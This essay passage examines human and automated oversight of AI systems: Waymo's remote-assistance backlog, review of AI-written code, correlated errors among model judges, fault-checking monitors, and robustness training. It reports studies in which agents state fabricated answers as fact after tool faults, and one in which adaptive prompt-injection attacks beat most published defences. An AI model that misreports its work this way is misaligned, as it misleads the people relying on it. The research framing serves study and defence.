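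Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, relies on escalation. Its remote assistants do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they answer requests from the cars, which can accept or reject their advice. This arrangement gives no protection when a car mistakes something abnormal for something normal, such as a closed lane for an open one, because nothing prompts it to ask for help. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars in November after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The cars in those incidents may or may not have asked for help. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company had paused all its freeway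 driving in the United States earlier that month after a ban in California.

A human reviewer can also give the wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The senator's staff asked seven companies how often remote assistants step in, and all seven refused to say, so outsiders can't tell how heavily the cars depend on human help or whether the companies employ enough people to provide it.

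### Checking a random sample

Random sampling avoids the circularity, because the sample includes outputs that neither the model nor a detector found suspicious. If a share p of all outputs is wrong, the probability that n randomly chosen outputs are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% sure that errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000, an organisation needs a sample without errors that is large enough to have had at most a 5% chance of coming out clean at that error rate:

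n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

At two minutes each, 30,000 reviews take 1,000 hours, about a month's work for six people. If the sample contains one error, the number needed rises to about 47,000. Even a system that makes one error in 100,000 outputs, a tenth of the target rate, would produce a sample of 30,000 with no errors only about three times in four. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise 70%, they need about 43,000 outputs in which they find nothing wrong.

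An organisation can use sampling to estimate how common errors are, but sampling prevents very few of them. A sample of 30,000 from one day's million outputs would contain about three of the 100 errors, and the other 97 would go through. Reviewers can also check the detector by sampling outputs that it passed.

A sample also describes only the period and conditions it came from. Reviewers who sampled a robotaxi fleet's decisions in an ordinary month would find few dark traffic lights, so they would learn little about how the fleet behaves when a city loses power.

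### When every request comes at once

Staffing calculations usually start from averages, which are a good guide only if cases need attention independently of one another. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. It doesn't publish how often the cars request help, so the other numbers here are invented. Suppose each car sends one request an hour, for a total of 50 a minute. If each takes 30 seconds to answer, 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. If the requests are independent, the number per minute will typically differ from 50 by about 7, the square root of 50. It will practically never reach 140, so the assistants appear to have plenty of spare time.

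Then the power fails in one city, and 800 cars begin to request help after every three minutes of driving. Even if an assistant picked up each request at once, these cars would make about 230 requests a minute. The other 2,200 cars would add 37, for a total almost twice what the assistants can handle. About 103 answers a minute remain for the 800 cars, so each car gets one roughly every 7.7 minutes, driving for three of those minutes and standing still for the rest.

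Twice as many assistants could cope with this surge, but on ordinary days they would be busy only 18% of the time. The queue would also disappear if the 800 cars sent a quarter as many requests.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also describes a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation, which created a backlog and led some cars to add to the congestion.

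According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some signals went dark as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops there of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so we don't know how many of the cars were waiting for an assistant.

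At a hearing in March 2026, city officials said they had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times on the evening of the power cut, and that one member of staff had spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo blamed the surge in requests for the hotline delays as well, according to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The power cut had therefore overloaded both the staff who advised the cars and those who were supposed to answer the city, so the city had an override in McCallum's sense but could not get anyone to operate it.

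Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, because the rule for when to request help is part of how the cars drive. Waymo says it adopted the rule out of caution early in its deployment. With a small fleet, an unnecessary request takes a few seconds of an assistant's time. The rule did not account for the delay such a request causes for all the other cars when hundreds send requests at once.

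A person who drives past two or three dark traffic signals concludes that the power is out and needs no separate explanation for the next one. Waymo's cars noticed the anomaly but apparently could not carry an explanation from one intersection to the next, so assistants had to deal with the same power cut again and again. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking each other, and that such a jam may be hard to clear if remote assistance treats each car independently.

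Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars context they had lacked and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an internal alert so that staff can respond sooner. Waymo's managers told the hearing that they had improved staffing for major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that they could not say how many people they had added. The article also mentions a state law that, from July 2026, requires companies to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

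The new measures mostly address power cuts. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting unexpected situations as the company enters more cities. Any such situation that affects many cars at once could produce another surge. The fleet grew by half between February and November 2026, so Waymo would need about 105 assistants on duty to keep February's ratio of assistants to cars.

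### What happened when a company doubled its code

If people can't review work as fast as machines produce it, quality ought to suffer when AI multiplies a company's output. Software is a good place to look for this effect, because companies record every change to their code and who reviewed it. Developers submit changes in pull requests, which colleagues can examine before the changes are merged into the product.

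In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company first reached the target in the tenth month. By then AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests.

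| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, but it doesn't always, as the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment show.

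These percentages hide a change in the other direction. Because the total tripled, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds. People were examining more code than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. (Both estimates assume that the earlier percentages and the earlier volume describe the same period.)

Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, nine in ten pull requests with written human comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because it sent a smaller share of its code through this kind of review, not because reviewers worked faster.

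Less complete evidence from other projects points the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half from early 2024, both for code with traceable use of AI and for code without it. Wordier code, rather than less attention, could explain some of that fall. The share of pull requests without traceable AI that received a human review stayed at about 80%. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, 79% of the merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Automating part of the review does not necessarily reduce people's work. After projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate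 or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026).

Yet He and colleagues found no sign that quality had collapsed. The share of pull requests that were reversions, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly across the company. In the two weeks after merging a pull request written by AI, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than to submit a new feature. If weaker review had let through many changes that broke the product, developers would probably have undone many of them and the share of reversions would have risen, so the result is evidence against the most pessimistic prediction.

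But a reversion rate counts only the errors that somebody noticed and chose to undo. It leaves out faults that developers repaired with a further change, faults nobody has found yet, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. The rate can also fall while the number of reversions grows. It fell here because pull requests per developer rose to about 1.8 times their earlier level, while reversions per developer rose to about 1.4 times theirs.

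Rare, serious errors would barely affect the reversion rate. If one pull request in 10,000 had a serious fault, about 20 of the 196,212 would have one, and tripling that number would hardly change the rate even if developers reverted every one. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so He and colleagues do not treat it as typical.

The study therefore weakens the claim that quality must fall quickly once people stop checking everything. People did not keep up, though, and the company let much of its code through without human review. He and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which changes can go without human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Random samples would help with keeping track. If reviewers carefully examined 300 randomly chosen changes from the unread code and correctly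 judged them all sound, the company could be 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 100 of the changes in that code had a serious fault, which a reversion rate cannot establish.

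## Checking by other models and by fixed rules

At the software company He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers came to examine a larger share of the pull requests than people did. An automatic checker can look at every output and doesn't get tired. It can be a second model that judges the first one's work, or a fixed rule, which is ordinary code that tests whether a result meets a stated condition. Both catch honest mistakes more easily than attempts to deceive overseers, because the model isn't hiding its honest mistakes.

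### How much a second model adds

Suppose two models check the same outputs and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of the errors pass both checks. But if the second model misses 60% of the errors the first one missed, 6% pass both, so the second check catches 40% of the remaining errors instead of 90%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the models miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, the share that passes both is

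p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is zero if they are independent. When both models miss 10%, the square root is 0.09, so the 6% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Shared training may not explain the whole difference, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. But more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Models that marked other models' answers also tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they accepted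 wrong answers that they would have given too.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured overlap in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. The basic version of the measure is therefore

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

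If the two models agree in this sense on 91% of questions, the result is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among 130 models, mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose. Model judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. Both studies relied largely on multiple-choice questions, and the models they tested are now old.

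Work from 2026 confirms the problem on other tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the number of independent votes they were worth was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and many of the items divide people, so some of these errors are defensible readings. Maths problems have definite answers, but *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 problems, 5.2% of the set, so no vote among them could have produced the right answers.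 That rate is about 2.5 times what the correlations between pairs of models predict, although the estimate rests on only those 17 problems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports shared errors even between language models and a different type of automatic judge.

Choosing a checker from another company may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one method of reading the activations, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Both models accepted 8.9% of false claims in the mixed pairs and 9.8% in the same-family pairs. With another method, the share was slightly higher for the mixed pairs. The formula also gives a small difference, because when two checkers each miss 10% of errors, lowering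 the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that passes both only from 4.2% to 3.3%. Using a less accurate checker from another company can easily cancel that gain.

### Why it can still be worth having

A second model helps less when its errors are correlated with the first model's, but it still helps. In a well-known experiment from 1986, 27 programmers independently wrote a program to decide when to launch a missile interceptor, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Out of a million test inputs, there were 429 on which at least two of the 48 programs failed, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. But when three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Many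 of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification that all the agents used.

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026). The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. If they had missed errors independently, we would expect them to have found all 100. The seven they missed were all omissions, which a reviewer can notice only by knowing what ought to be there. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and none of the reviews raised the possibility that the researchers had left some out.

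Litvak did not measure false alarms, and combining the comments of several reviewers also combines their false alarms. The 11 systems in the main comparison made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers. Some were duplicates and others may have pointed to real faults in the original papers, but somebody would have to sort through them.

A reviewer's skill may also matter more than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model in new conversations found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A small model from another company did no better than the original model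 reviewing its own work.

The best single judges are about as reliable as people on some tasks. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether agents' work met specific requirements. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on requirements that the work met and on those it did not. On research reports, the best model scored 94.7% and people scored 94.5%. On records of coding work, another model scored 89.4% and people scored 90.5%.

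### Checking an answer against the tools' records

A judge needs something to compare the answer with. In one comparison in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges that saw the source document had a balanced accuracy of at least 77.5%, while judges that did not see it scored at most 58.7% (guessing gives 50%). To check an agent's work, a judge can use the record of what the agent's tools returned.

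Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford tested this kind of check in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026). They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a web server, and injected faults into the tools. Some faults produced an error message, while others returned part of the data as if it were complete. In 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents answered correctly 45.6% of the time, from 19% for Llama-3.1-8B to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended in fabrication, which Kaynar and colleagues define as stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. In the remaining runs, the agent reported that it could not get the answer or gave none.

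An agent can fabricate a result in this sense without inventing anything. One agent received only half the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. Partial data led to fabrication in 38% of runs, compared with 15% when the system refused permission to read a file. Telling agents never to make up a value reduced fabrication overall but not on partial data, since an agent that hasn't detected the missing rows has no basis for applying the instruction.

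Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. Once an error had appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed each step and could instruct the agent to change its approach. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code looked for the answer's main figures in the tools' outputs and recalculated totals, averages and counts. If the answer passed, the stronger model checked only whether the answer addressed the right question. If the answer failed, the agent could revise it once.

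The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama agents gained most, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less but also gave fewer correct answers. Most of the improvement remained when the model's final check was switched off. An earlier version, which relied on the model alone to detect fabricated answers, had worked badly. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

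The monitor helped least with silent errors. On partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs the monitor never acted, because no error message appeared and the agent's total matched the rows it had received. Comparing an answer with the record can catch an agent that departs from it, but can't detect errors in the record itself.

### Rules that test the record itself

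The simplest fixed rule is a range check, which rejects a value outside set limits. If a car's tank holds 60 litres, a range check will reject a reading of 400 but accept one of 40 even when the true figure is 20. An invariant is a relation between values that must always hold, and it can expose an error even when each value looks reasonable.

Suppose an agent asks a catalogue of 400 tissue samples how many are human liver samples. The catalogue contains 120 human samples, of which 30 are from the liver, but a fault makes it ignore the part of the request about the liver. It returns 120, which is a possible answer and passes a range check of 0 to 400. But every human sample either is from the liver or is not, so

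(human and liver) + (human and not liver) = (all human)

With a working catalogue, the counts for "liver" and "not liver" add up to 30 + 90 = 120. The faulty catalogue ignores both terms, so its counts add up to 120 + 120 = 240, and a program can detect the error without being given the right answer. However, the rule would miss an error in which the catalogue lists ten liver samples as kidney, because the counts would still add up to 20 + 100 = 120.

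Checking for contradictions also works on models. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, but a model that accepts only the false claim passes the check just as a correct model does.

### Warning an agent or withholding the value

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) built invariants into a system called SilentGuard, described in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They first tested 15 public research databases with requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name. Eleven databases answered at least one faulty request as if it were correct. Some of the counts they returned were far too large, one by a factor of 691.

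SilentGuard is part of the software that runs an agent's tool calls. When the agent requests a count, SilentGuard makes the extra queries needed to check the invariant. If the numbers don't add up, it repeats the call once, and if they still don't, it withholds the count. The agent may report only a count that has passed the check. Otherwise, it must say that the answer cannot be determined. Dip and colleagues compared this with less strict measures, using seven open-weight models and six kinds of fault that the invariant can detect.

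| What the software does | Correct answers without a fault | Wrong answers with a fault | Wrong answers, best to worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs no check | 84.9% | 74.0% | 32% to 87% |
| Warns the agent | 86.3% | 70.1% | 19% to 87% |
| Warns the agent and lets it say "cannot be determined" | 83.5% | 18.2% | 0% to 59% |
| Withholds the value | 84.9% | 1.7% | 0% to 3.7% |

A warning alone made little difference because the agents usually reported the suspect number anyway. Zhang and Li similarly found agents that noticed a problem but did not act on it. Allowing the agents to give no number helped a great deal on average, but one model was still wrong 59% of the time.

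Dip and colleagues also tested the effects of evidence and enforcement separately, and found that a judge model needed both. When the judge saw only the ordinary results, about 71% of answers were wrong, whether it could block the value or only advise the agent. The figure was still 71% when it also saw the invariant's extra counts but could only advise. When it saw those counts and could block the value, 6.1% of answers were wrong.

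Three newer models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family gave wrong answers in 70.2% of faulty runs without a check and in 0.5% with SilentGuard. The effect of a warning varied widely between models. It reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers from 89% to 11%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59% to 63%.

SilentGuard achieves its low error rate mostly by giving no answer. With a fault present, its agents said in 95.8% of runs that the count could not be determined, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of calls were faulty, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with 90% and 24.6% without it. Somebody still has to deal with the unanswered tasks, so SilentGuard is worthwhile where a wrong number would do more harm than a delay.

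Some rules help an agent recover from an error. Dip and colleagues tested agents on nine real databases, using documentation that misnamed one filter. A rule that rejects any filter missing from the database's published list raised the share of correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%, because it stopped the faulty request before it ran and the agent could try another.

### Foreseen and unforeseen errors

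Fixed rules are reliable only for the anomalies their designers foresaw. After completing SilentGuard, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the software on them without an agent. Wrong results fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, a much smaller improvement than before, and all the remaining errors came from faults that did not violate the invariant. Many outputs have no exact invariant. Dip and colleagues found one for 61 of 84 operations that public databases offer, but no equation holds for every sound letter to a customer.

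A second model can find anomalies without a rule for each one. Litvak drew the planted errors from a list of 62 types, and the AI reviewers found most of the errors without instructions for each type. But the reviewers all failed on omissions, so adding models may leave the same gap. A designer who knows about the gap can sometimes close it with a rule, such as one that rejects any paper without a statement about exclusions.

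How far a checker may intervene should depend on how often it is wrong. A broken invariant is close to proof of an error if the data has no missing values and didn't change between queries, so withholding the result is reasonable. The rules that SilentGuard learned from past examples can be wrong, and it only issues a warning when one fails. Kaynar and colleagues' early monitor shows the risk of giving a fallible model a veto. A model's warning is better used to prompt a second look by the agent or a person.

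### AI help for human reviewers

A model can also work alongside human reviewers and help them find errors. At the AAAI-26 conference, organisers added AI-written reviews of research papers to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses, in which people preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. They also complained that the AI misread some equations and tables and had difficulty telling serious problems from minor ones. The survey measured opinions, not whether the reviews helped people catch more errors.

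A critique can also pull its readers towards one view. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove that the critique narrowed the ratings, but anchoring on it would produce this pattern.

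Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured how AI help affected accuracy in judging whether 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini were factually correct. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

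Jain and colleagues then gave people different kinds of help with the 280 difficult sentences. Seeing the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made people rely on it too much, including when it was wrong. People did best when they saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found and made the judgement themselves. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that people's accuracy on the difficult sentences rose to about 85%. This result fits Mitchell and colleagues' advice that reviewers should record their own view before seeing the machine's.

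As people got better at the task with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the kinds of help that pushed them towards the AI's answer made them less accurate. An organisation that gives its reviewers an AI assistant would therefore need to keep testing whether they do better with it than without it.

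## Training models to handle unexpected inputs

Unlike human reviewers, detectors and automatic checkers, training can change how the model itself responds to unexpected inputs. The main question is whether training on some of these inputs also helps the model handle others.

### Varied and hostile examples

The simplest method is data augmentation, in which designers add altered copies of the training examples. They might flip, blur or darken a photograph of a dog and keep the label "dog", so that the model learns to ignore those changes. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one kind of distortion outperformed people on images with that distortion, but did extremely poorly on images with other kinds. For example, training on images covered in black and white dots did not help classifiers recognise images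 with another type of grainy noise.

Robots can practise in a simulator that varies friction, weight and size at random from one attempt to the next. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. The real hand could keep working when researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, neither of which had happened in the simulator. This kind of training can therefore carry over to some new conditions, perhaps because a glove mostly changes friction, which the simulator had already varied. The hand was still unreliable, and solved only 20% of the hardest scrambles.

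Adversarial training replaces random variation with a search for the worst case. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2017:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training input, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. S is the set of disturbances that the designers want the model to withstand, such as changing each pixel by at most a small amount. The inner step searches for the disturbance δ in S that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer step then adjusts θ to reduce that loss, and training repeats the two steps many times.

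The objective does not reward the model for withstanding changes outside S. Suppose a factory camera sorts two types of tile. Type A has a bright spot, one pixel wide, in one corner and is also very slightly lighter overall than type B. A model that uses only the spot will withstand a small change in lighting, but a speck of dirt on the spot will make it misclassify the tile. Adding up the brightness of the whole tile instead will make the model withstand the dirt, but a small change in every pixel can shift the total enough to cause an error. If S contains only small changes to every pixel, adversarial training will push the model towards relying on the spot and leave it vulnerable to dirt.

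Adding dirt to S doesn't solve this. A light tile without a spot could be a dirty tile of type A or a tile of type B under a brighter lamp, and no rule based on these two clues can distinguish them. A model needs another clue to handle both dirt and brighter light. Real images offer many more clues than these tiles, but the same conflict can arise. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

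Hidden instructions are harder to defend against than dirt or poor lighting, because an attacker can study the defence and adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences of language models against prompt injection and similar attacks. In the original tests, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of them. The original tests had mainly shown that the defences stopped attacks that were not designed to beat them. Later defences may do better, but a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence works.

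### Broader data and simulated rare events

Training on a much wider range of data has improved robustness more than adding distortions has. In 2021, OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on 400 million images and their captions from the internet. CLIP correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet's photographs, the same as a standard network trained on ImageNet's labelled examples. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the standard network's accuracy fell to 25.2%, while CLIP's fell only to 60.2%. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022) compared several possible reasons for CLIP's robustness and found that the main one was the diversity of its training images.

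But CLIP was right on only 88% of handwritten digits, worse than a very simple program that compares raw pixels, because its training data contained almost no images like them. OpenAI's researchers concluded that CLIP did little to solve the underlying problem of brittleness and mostly avoided it by making fewer inputs unfamiliar. The leading models of 2026 have learned from far more data than CLIP, but the visual tests late that year showed that they still misread pictures that people find easy.

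Some events are too rare or too dangerous to collect in large numbers, so developers simulate them. Waymo (2026) describes the Waymo World Model, which produces simulated drives for the company's software. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Because of those videos, the simulator can draw on things Waymo's cars have never encountered, which would be impossible if it had been trained only on the company's own drives. Waymo trained it further to produce camera images and the output of lidar, the laser sensor that measures distance. Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, an elephant, and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

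Engineers can change a scene by describing it in words, by rearranging the road layout, signals and other road users, or by altering what the Waymo car does. The last option lets them replay a real drive and find out, for example, whether the car could safely have kept going where it yielded. The system can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

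Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses Genie 3's simulated worlds to train its driving software on rare cases. Waymo also calls them a more rigorous safety benchmark. Its announcement gives no figures for how much the simulations improve driving, or for how closely simulated hazards, such as an elephant, behave like real ones. Software trained this way could learn habits that work only in the simulator.

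Engineers also have to think of a scene, or find a video of it, before they can simulate it. The closed lanes and police hand signals that led to Waymo's recall in November 2026 were much more ordinary than an elephant, though Waymo may well have simulated both. The backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut is a clearer example of what can be missed, because a simulation of what one car sees would not have revealed it.

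### Changing the rules in the middle of a game

In 2019, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes the programme's aim as developing AI systems that act appropriately when something violates their assumptions about the world. The programme sorted novelties into eight kinds: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. It tested whether systems detected a novelty and how well they adapted to it.

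One of the tests used the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes an agent that played runs of 100 games against three programmed opponents. At some point in each run, an independent evaluator changed something about the game and kept the change for the rest of the run. The changes came in three families, each with three levels of difficulty. The table shows the results without a change and for four of the nine combinations of family and difficulty.

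| Change | Detection score | Games won | Games won by the best competing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| First family, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Second family, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Second family, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Third family, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

A high win rate is poor evidence that the agent noticed a change. On the hard changes in the third family, the agent had one of its lowest detection scores but won more games than it did without any change. On the hard changes in the first family, it scored higher on detection but won only 29% of its games. Across all nine combinations, the correlation between detection and winning was only about 0.17. Some changes may have made the game easier, and an agent that works out its best move afresh each turn can adapt to a change without detecting it.

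Detection seems to matter more for people. *NovPhy* (2023) tested people on a physics game with eight kinds of novelty in five types of problem, and they scored above 80% in most of the 40 combinations. In nearly all the combinations, how well people adapted was related to whether they had detected the change. In some, the longer they took to detect it, the worse they did.

The Monopoly agent was built for a single game, and much more general systems have since replaced agents of its kind. Language-model agents faced a similar situation in Kraishan's trials, where tools failed mid-task, and they often missed failures that produced no error message.

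### Why scoring can reward guessing

A model that can't handle an unexpected question can still avoid a wrong answer by declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

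Developers use such scores to decide which versions of a model to keep, so the scoring also influences how models behave outside tests. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy score was slightly lower.

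The remedy they propose is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a user wants an answer only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. A right answer then earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is 60% sure can expect

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

from answering, so it should abstain. At 80%, it can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it should answer. For any threshold t, the penalty that makes a model indifferent at exactly that level of confidence is t / (1 − t), which gives 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.)

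Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because how confident a model should be before answering depends on the use. A student revising for a quiz may welcome a guess, but someone asking how many people a lift can carry should not get one. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess for the student and decline to answer about the lift.

Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. They had been given the rule, so they evidently overestimated how often they were right.

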